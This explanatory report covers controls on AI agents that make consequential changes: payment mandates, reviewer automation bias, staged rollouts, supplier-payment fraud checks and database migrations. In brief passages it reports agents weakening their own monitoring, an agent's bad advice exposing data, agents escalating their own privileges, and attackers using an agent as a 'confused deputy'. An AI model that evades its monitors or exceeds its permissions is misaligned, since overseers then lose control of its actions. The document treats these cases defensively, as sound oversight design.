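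AP2 reduces the chance that an old mandate is misused. An open mandate must name the agent's key so no other agent can use the mandate, and AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still allows the agent to finish. An agent must not present the mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected, since it could otherwise buy several baskets with one approval. AP2 makes the agent responsible for following this rule, so a careful payment company would also keep its own record of used mandates.

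In the IMDA's framework, the Hong Kong company Terminal 3 describes a similar arrangement for an agent that pays its staff. Before each monthly payroll run, the human resources director signs an authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use and sets a ceiling for the total transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. Because the ceiling applies to the total, it would not by itself catch two employees' salaries being swapped.

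Most public evidence on these systems so far comes from demonstrations. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports that an agent bought a cup of coffee on instructions that the customer had recorded in advance. This shows that the payment can go through, but not how often agents buy the wrong thing. Card companies don't routinely pass on what a customer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is developing a framework for sharing this information, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

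### Whether people catch the mistakes

Requiring approval before an irreversible step assumes that the approver would notice a mistake. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show that users approve without checking, because if one request in 200 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.5% of requests.

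Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers know the right answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 breast scans, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82% correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong.

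This tendency to accept a computer's advice over one's own judgment is called automation bias. Its size varies a lot between studies. *Automation Bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed 74 studies and pooled results from those on medical decision software. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice, a much smaller effect than one might expect from the mammography figures.

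Rare mistakes are also harder to notice. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Someone reviewing a fairly reliable agent is also looking for something rare. Doctors reading scans and volunteers searching pictures do different work from an administrator approving a deletion, so the exact numbers won't carry over. But the results are consistent with one another, and they give a company little reason to assume that its reviewers catch nearly everything.

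Confirmation also depends on the agent asking for it. OpenAI's January 2025 system card for Operator reports that the agent asked for confirmation 92% of the time on average across 607 tasks involving risky actions. That model is now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it helps show how the two weaknesses combine. If an agent asks before 92% of its harmful actions and the reviewer catches half of those, 46% of the harmful actions are stopped. If the gateway triggers the request instead of the agent, the reviewer is asked about every harmful action that passes through the gateway.

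### The objection that approval becomes a formality

Critics of human approval argue that people stop reading the prompts, so approval delays changes without protecting the company. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports a similar warning from Ryan Galluzzo, who leads digital identity work at the US standards institute NIST and calls the risk "consent exhaustion". Time pressure alone makes this plausible, since a reviewer with 200 requests in an eight-hour day has an average of 2.4 minutes for each, even without a break.

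The most common reply is to ask people for approval less often, and there is good evidence that companies can do this. Anthropic wrote in October 2025 that confining its coding agent to permitted files and network addresses had cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. In its auto mode, a model decides which of the remaining actions to block. Anthropic reported that this model blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Missing about one in six may be acceptable for routine edits, which people barely read anyway, but it is too many for steps like deleting a production database, which should still go to a person.

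There is less evidence that people review more carefully when they get fewer prompts. The closest evidence is from medicine. *Improving Acceptance of Computerized Prescribing Alerts in Ambulatory Care* (Shah et al., 2006) studied a system that interrupted doctors only for the most serious drug warnings, 29% of the total. Doctors accepted 67% of the interrupting alerts, while earlier studies of drug alerts had often found that doctors overrode most of them. The study had no control group, and accepting a warning doesn't prove that the doctor judged it well, but the result is consistent with people paying more attention to interruptions when they are rare.

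In version 1.5 of its framework (May 2026), the IMDA advises companies to monitor the reviewers. A low override rate, meaning that reviewers seldom reject or change what the agent proposes, may be a sign of rubber-stamping, and very short response times may be a sign of fatigue. The IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues' and requiring a written reason for high-risk decisions.

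These measures take little effort and seem worth having, but the framework includes no test of whether they improve decisions. They are also ambiguous. If an agent makes one mistake in 200 requests, an excellent reviewer and one who approves everything will have almost the same override rate. A reviewer who knows they are being timed can wait a minute before clicking. Response times are more useful at the extremes, because a reviewer who approves a list of 412 accounts in three seconds cannot have read it.

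A company can estimate what share of mistakes its reviewers catch by planting requests that it knows to be wrong. The gateway keeps a hidden mark on each planted request and discards the request even if the reviewer approves it. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, so a close estimate takes several hundred planted requests.

Planted cases might also make reviewers more alert, by making mistakes less rare. If one real request in 200 is wrong and the company adds one planted request for every 20 real ones, about one in 19 of the requests that reviewers see will be wrong. This adds 5% to their workload. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007) provides some support for the idea. Several other remedies failed, but short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback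 helped volunteers find rare targets afterwards.

The method Wolfe and colleagues tested included feedback, so reviewers should learn straight away when they have approved a planted mistake. The planted mistakes have to resemble the agent's real ones. For example, a list of 412 inactive accounts that wrongly includes 30 imported that afternoon is a fairer test than a request to delete every customer.

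## The full sequence for an access rule, a supplier payment and a database migration

Some changes depend more than others on the approver's attention. In the three invented examples below, measurements can catch most mistakes in the sign-in rule before a person has to decide anything. The supplier payment depends far more on people, because the company's own records don't show who owns a new bank account. The database migration is almost entirely reversible until its last step, after which it can hardly be reversed.

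### A stricter sign-in rule

In the earlier example of the company with 1,200 accounts, an agent proposed requiring every sign-in to come from a managed laptop and include a second proof of identity. The rule applies to everyone, so it goes into the highest tier. The replay has already shown that the rule would block the emergency administrator account and staff with no registered phone, and the person responsible for contractors' access has decided to lend them managed laptops. A separate program then confirms, from the access system itself, that the rule exempts the emergency account and that at least two ordinary administrators meet its conditions.

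Staged rollout provides most of the remaining protection. Microsoft sells an agent for this, and its *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout* describes how the agent divides users into five phases, starting with small groups that existing rules rarely block. An administrator starts each phase and can edit the groups. A copy of the rule stays in report-only mode for all users, so it keeps collecting data on users the live rule hasn't reached. If the live rule blocks more than 10% of sign-ins, the rollout stops and the rule returns to report-only mode. Changing the rule's requirements cancels the rollout, so nobody can swap in a different rule halfway through.

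The early phases cover people who seldom have trouble with existing rules. They will probably have little trouble with this one, so these phases should cause little disruption but won't show much about how the rule will affect the contractors later. The 10% limit is also loose. The 37 accounts flagged in the replay were only 3.4% of those that signed in, so the rollout could have continued even with problems in all of them. The company should also require that no administrator loses access in any phase.

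Microsoft distinguishes user lockout, where people can't reach their applications, from administrator lockout, where nobody can manage the system. People lose working hours during a user lockout, but an administrator can end it by turning the rule off. The rollout therefore becomes irreversible at the start of the phase that includes the last administrators who could turn off the rule. Those administrators belong in the final phase, which a person should start only after signing in successfully with an emergency account.

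The administrator who starts that phase can't judge the result from their own session. According to Microsoft, its service issues an access token at sign-in, a temporary pass that lasts one hour by default. The administrator might therefore keep working for most of an hour after the rule has shut them out. A colleague should try a fresh sign-in while that session still works.

A person who relies entirely on the agent adds little protection. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that in March 2026 a Meta employee followed incorrect advice from an in-house agent and, by doing so, gave engineers unauthorised access to sensitive company and user data for almost two hours. Meta said that the agent had only answered a question and that the employee could have prevented the incident with other checks. The administrator who starts each phase should therefore see the measured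 lockouts as well as the agent's suggestion to continue.

### Emergency accounts

Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts, exempt from every rule that blocks or restricts sign-in. They should use a different sign-in method from the ordinary administrators, so that a phone network outage can't disable both methods. The company keeps the credentials in fireproof safes at separate locations, alerts other administrators whenever someone uses an account, and tests the accounts at least every 90 days.

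Emergency accounts should also hold their powers permanently, because an approval step can itself cause a lockout. In one of Microsoft's examples, every administrator must request their powers and have the request approved before using them. If no approver is left and no administrator's powers are active, nobody can approve a request. Microsoft also warns against letting automated clean-up remove emergency accounts' credentials for lack of use, since an agent that deletes inactive accounts could remove the company's only way to regain access.

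An account that no rule restricts is attractive to attackers, and the alert arrives only after someone has signed in, so no agent should be able to read its credentials. If the emergency accounts fail too, the company has to ask Microsoft to intervene, then wait.

### Access that continues after the company withdraws it

Suppose a contractor leaves at 9:00 and an administrator disables the account immediately. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) reports that the contractor's existing access token can still work for up to 90 minutes, even if the administrator also cancels the longer-lasting tokens used to get new access tokens.

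Some services, such as Exchange, Teams and SharePoint, close the gap sooner. Microsoft notifies them when an administrator disables an account, and they then refuse the old token, typically within 15 minutes. But tokens in these sessions can last up to 28 hours, because the services rely on the notification instead of an early expiry. The arrangement doesn't cover guest accounts, which companies often give to contractors. Other applications issue their own session tokens, which Microsoft's identity service can't directly revoke.

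Changes to sign-in rules and group membership can take up to a day to reach these services. Each rollout phase should therefore last at least a day, since a two-hour phase could look harmless only because the rule hasn't fully taken effect. When the company withdraws an individual's access, it should edit the group and end the person's sessions, then check the applications that keep their own sessions. These steps can't recover files already downloaded, such as a payroll file the contractor downloaded at 8:55.

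### Why an agent must not alter its own permissions

Every gate in this sequence depends on the agent lacking some permission, so an agent that can grant itself that permission can bypass the gate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend prohibiting agents from modifying their own privileges. Delegated powers should have an expiry time and a record of who granted them.

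An agent can loosen its own restrictions without having a hostile goal. According to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents doing routine repair and migration work weakened the systems that monitored them because they took ordinary coding instructions as permission to do so.

Microsoft's identity service won't assign agents the roles of Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator or User Administrator, because Microsoft designed such powers for "a human administrator with careful intent". Conditional Access Administrator, the role for managing sign-in rules, also isn't on the list of roles agents may hold. Even an administrator can't give an agent permission to manage all roles.

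Indirect routes are harder to close. An agent that cleans up group membership could add itself to a group that can open the payroll files. It could also ask a more powerful agent to make the change, or edit a script that later runs under an administrator's account. Microsoft keeps agents out of groups that can carry administrator roles, but an ordinary group can still give access to sensitive files. Microsoft's restrictions also don't govern permissions inside a bank's system or a company's own database.

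The company therefore needs to calculate what each agent could do after a proposed change. If an agent proposes a change that would increase its own powers, or those of an agent it can instruct, the policy engine should reject the change. A person can still make it from an account that no agent can use.

### New bank details and a large invoice

The second change begins with an email from a regular supplier asking the company to use a new bank account, followed by an invoice for $240,000. An agent matches the invoice with the purchase order, then drafts a payment and an edit to the supplier's record. Both go into the highest tier.

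Simulation confirms that the invoice isn't a duplicate and that the total matches the order, but a fraudster who had read the supplier's email could write an invoice that passes both checks. Staged rollout is unavailable because there is only one payment. Most of the protection comes from confirming the account through a separate channel. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* advises never making a payment change without verifying it with the intended recipient.

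An employee calls the supplier on a number that the company had before the email arrived, and asks the supplier to read out the new account number. If the employee read it out instead, a distracted supplier might just say yes. An incoming call can't replace this check, even if the voice is familiar, because voices can be cloned. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that business email scams using AI-written messages and cloned voices cost companies more than $30 million in 2025, and the FBI says its figures for AI-assisted fraud could be too low.

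Some banks also offer a payee-name check. The paying bank asks the receiving bank whether the account number belongs to the name on the payment, and the answer is a match, a near match or no match. The check catches a mistyped digit or an account in a stranger's name. It is weaker against a fraudster who has opened an account under a similar company name, especially if staff are used to dismissing near matches caused by a missing "Ltd". A failed check should stop the payment, and staff should still make the phone call after a match.

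After the call, the company saves the new details but pays nothing into the new account for five working days. It notifies the supplier's old contacts so that the real supplier can object. If the invoice falls due sooner, the company can pay the old account. That is the right account if the request was fraudulent, and if the supplier really has closed it, the bank will normally return the money.

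Releasing the payment is the irreversible step. An ordinary transfer may wait some hours before the bank sends it, and the bank can sometimes stop it during that time. An instant payment reaches the recipient within seconds, and the paying bank generally can't take it back without the receiving side's cooperation. A large first payment to a new account should therefore go by ordinary transfer. A finance manager who didn't make the phone call compares the account number in the bank's own system with the one the supplier read out, then releases the payment there.

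### How much of the money comes back

If the payment goes to a fraudster, the company should immediately ask its bank to recall it. In the United States, the FBI can also ask the receiving bank to freeze the account. Its 2025 figures cover 3,574 domestic incidents with total losses of $833 million, or about $233,000 each. Banks froze $507 million (61%) of this at the FBI's request.

Security Point Break (2026) gives the FBI's total for the year as 3,900 incidents and $1.16 billion in attempted theft, of which banks froze $679 million, or 58%. Subtracting the domestic cases leaves about 330 others, presumably involving foreign accounts, in which banks froze about 53% of the money.

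These rates are a poor guide to what a victim should expect. Frozen money hasn't necessarily been returned to its owner, and the figures include only the incidents that the FBI's recovery team handled. The FBI puts 2025 losses from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as suppliers or colleagues, at $3 billion. Even if all the frozen money had come from that kind of fraud, it would be less than a quarter of those losses. Recovery can also be slow when the recipient is honest, as Citibank's two-year dispute over the Revlon payment showed.

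The phone call is worthwhile even on optimistic assumptions about recovery. If one request in 200 to change bank details is fraudulent, the company recovers 61% of any loss, and the call exposes 90% of frauds, then by the earlier formula the call prevents an expected loss of 0.005 × $240,000 × 0.39 × 0.9, or about $421. Fifteen minutes of an employee's time costs about $19. The call would roughly break even if only one request in 4,500 were fraudulent.

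### How excess privilege defeats the approval

The six agencies' procurement scenario shows how an agent's permissions can undo these precautions. The hypothetical company had given its agent access to email, contract files and payments, so an attacker who took over a minor tool gained access to all three. The six agencies call this a "confused deputy" because the attacker uses a trusted agent to take actions the attacker has no permission to take directly.

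In the scenario, the attacker can approve payments directly, so no human approval is needed. If the company removed only that permission, the attacker could still edit the contract to match a false invoice. If the agent could also edit supplier records, the attacker could replace the supplier's phone number, and an employee who called to verify the account would reach the attacker. With access to email, the attacker could delete the real supplier's objection during the five-day hold. The approver would then see a matching contract, a confirmed account and no complaints, because the attacker had altered the records.

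Adding another approver who reads the same records would barely help. The agent needs to read invoices and draft payments, but not to edit contracts, contact numbers or the replies to notices. The guidance recommends separate roles for agents that read and agents that act, and temporary credentials for high-impact actions. The agent could still draft the payment, while the bank accepts a release only from the finance manager's own device.

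### Replacing a column in a live database

The third change is to the database of the online shop with 200,000 customers. The database stores each customer's full name in one column, and an agent proposes to replace this with separate columns for first and last names. If the agent made the whole change at once, any program that still used the old column would fail. According to PlanetScale, a database company, adding a column is generally low-risk, while changing or removing one is riskier.

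The usual solution, called "expand and contract", is to add the new structure, run both versions for a while, and only then remove the old one. Microsoft (2026) illustrates it with this same change to customer names. At the shop, it could work as follows.

1. The agent adds two empty columns. They accept blanks, since existing customers have no values in them yet, and every program continues to use the old column.
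2. The shop's programs start writing each new or edited name to both the old and new columns.
3. The agent copies the existing names into the new columns.
4. The programs start reading from the new columns, for 1% of customers first and then for everyone.
5. The database blocks programs from reading the old column, although they continue to write to it.
6. The programs stop writing to the old column, and an administrator deletes it.

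The shop has to start writing to both the old and new columns before the agent copies the old names. Otherwise, the new column would miss any edit a customer made after the agent had copied that name. Prisma's *Expand-and-contract migrations* puts the copying in the same transaction as the structural change and leaves the removal of the old column to a later step that someone can review separately.

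Independent verification is the main control for the database migration. The agent first makes the change on a database branch, where a program written by someone else joins each first and last name and compares the result with the original. Suppose 198,700 match and 1,300 don't, because the agent dropped middle names. The shop can correct this before any customer notices. The comparison can't detect every bad split, because if the agent puts part of a double surname in the first-name column, the joined name still matches. Someone who knows the naming customs of the shop's main markets should therefore check a sample.

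The weakest control is the search for programs that still need the old column. Liquibase, which makes database tools, advises removing the old structure only once nothing depends on it, and says both versions can coexist for as long as that takes. Step 5 should last about 95 days to catch programs that run only once a quarter, such as a tax report.

Until the end of step 5, the shop can return to the old column without losing data, because both versions are up to date. If the programs had stopped writing to the old column at step 4, it would be missing every later name change. At 100 changes a day, that is 9,500 after 95 days. The migration would still look reversible because the old column would exist, but going back would damage the records.

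The deletion in step 6 is the step that can't be undone. An administrator runs it from an account the agent can't use, following a request that specifies the exact database, table and column. Just before running it, the administrator confirms that nothing has tried to read the column during the waiting period. If something needs the column after all, the shop can restore it only from its backup.

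### When a backup counts

A backup protects data only if it is separate from that data. It must be impossible to delete the backup with the agent's credentials or with the command that deletes the original. PocketOS had backups, but lost access to them when the volume was deleted. Microsoft lets agents hold the Microsoft 365 Backup Administrator role, which a company shouldn't give to an agent that can also delete the data.

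Someone must also have tested the backup by restoring it. A nightly backup program can report success for months while omitting a table or encrypting the copy with a key that nobody kept. In a proper test, someone restores the copy to a separate server, checks that the records are complete, starts a program that uses them, and times the whole process. Copying 400 gigabytes at 100 megabytes a second takes about 67 minutes before anyone can start checking. Without this test, the recoverable share in the earlier risk formula is a guess.

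A full backup may also be unsuitable, because restoring it would erase every order placed since it ran. Besides the backup, the shop should export the old column with the customer numbers, after the last write and before the deletion, and practise loading the export into an empty table. It can then restore the names without changing the orders. The export contains personal data, so it needs an expiry date.

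### The three changes compared

| | Sign-in rule | Supplier payment | Database migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company simulate it? | Mostly, by replaying past sign-ins | Only the parts in its own records | Mostly, on a branch |
| Can it release the change in part? | Yes, group by group | No, with a single payment | Yes, until the deletion |
| Can it reverse the change? | Yes, while an administrator can sign in | Only with help from banks or the recipient | Yes, until the deletion |
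| Control that does most of the work | Staged rollout | Confirmation through a separate channel | Independent comparison of the old and new names |
| Main weakness | Accounts that rarely sign in | Simulation can't show who owns the account | Programs that rarely read the old column |
| What the human acts on | The phase that includes the last administrators | One payment to one confirmed account | The deletion of one named column |
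| What is left if it goes wrong | Emergency accounts | A recall or a frozen account | A tested, separate copy |

### Why the order matters

Cost is part of the reason for a fixed order. Suppose a simulation costs 10 cents and rejects 10% of proposals, while a human review costs $15 and rejects 5%. If the rejections are independent, simulating first costs an average of $13.60 per proposal, because nobody reviews proposals that fail the simulation. Reviewing first costs about $15.10. In general, the company should start with the check that has the lowest cost per rejection, which here is $1 for the simulation and $300 for the review.

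Safety can require steps to happen in a particular order, even when a different order would cost no more. If the agent saves the supplier's new contact details before the phone call, the employee will look up the fraudster's number. If the administrator tests the emergency account only after turning on the rule for everyone, they will find out too late if the account doesn't work. If the shop exports the old column while programs are still writing to it, the export may miss the last few names.

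A correction can also send a change back to an earlier stage. If the agent corrects one digit of the account number after the phone call, the employee has to call again because the supplier confirmed a different number. Software should record which version passed each check and block the release of any other version.

### Delay and reviewer time

The following illustrative estimates assume that staff time costs $75 an hour, as in the earlier examples, and that nothing fails.

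| Change | Assumed work by people | Staff time | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in rule | 30 minutes on the replay, 15 on the contractors, 20 on emergency accounts, 10 on each of five phases | 115 minutes | $144 | 17 days: seven in report-only mode, two for each phase |
| Supplier payment | 15 minutes for the call, 10 for a second person to approve the record, 12 to release the payment | 37 minutes | $46 | Five working days |
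| Database migration | 30 minutes on the plan, 60 on mismatched names, 60 on testing the copy, 30 on the switch and deletion | 180 minutes | $225 | 10 days until the new columns are in use, 105 until the deletion |

The longest delay, in the database migration, does the least harm. The shop benefits from the new columns after ten days, and keeping the old one for another 95 days requires little more than storage. The five-day hold on the payment does no harm if the invoice isn't due for a month. The delay to the sign-in rule is more serious because the last group keeps the weaker sign-in for 15 days, until its phase begins. If attackers were already using stolen passwords, the company could shorten the phases to a few hours, but it would then learn little about services that take up to a day to apply the rule.

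Of the three changes, a supplier payment takes the least staff time but occurs most often. A company that handles 20 payments a month with new bank details would spend about 12 hours on them. Later invoices from the same suppliers don't need the call or the hold, as long as the details stay the same.

The hour allowed for the 1,300 mismatched names is the least certain figure. It is enough only if a program first groups the names by cause, so that one decision about middle names settles hundreds at once. Checking the names one by one, at a minute each, would take almost 22 hours.
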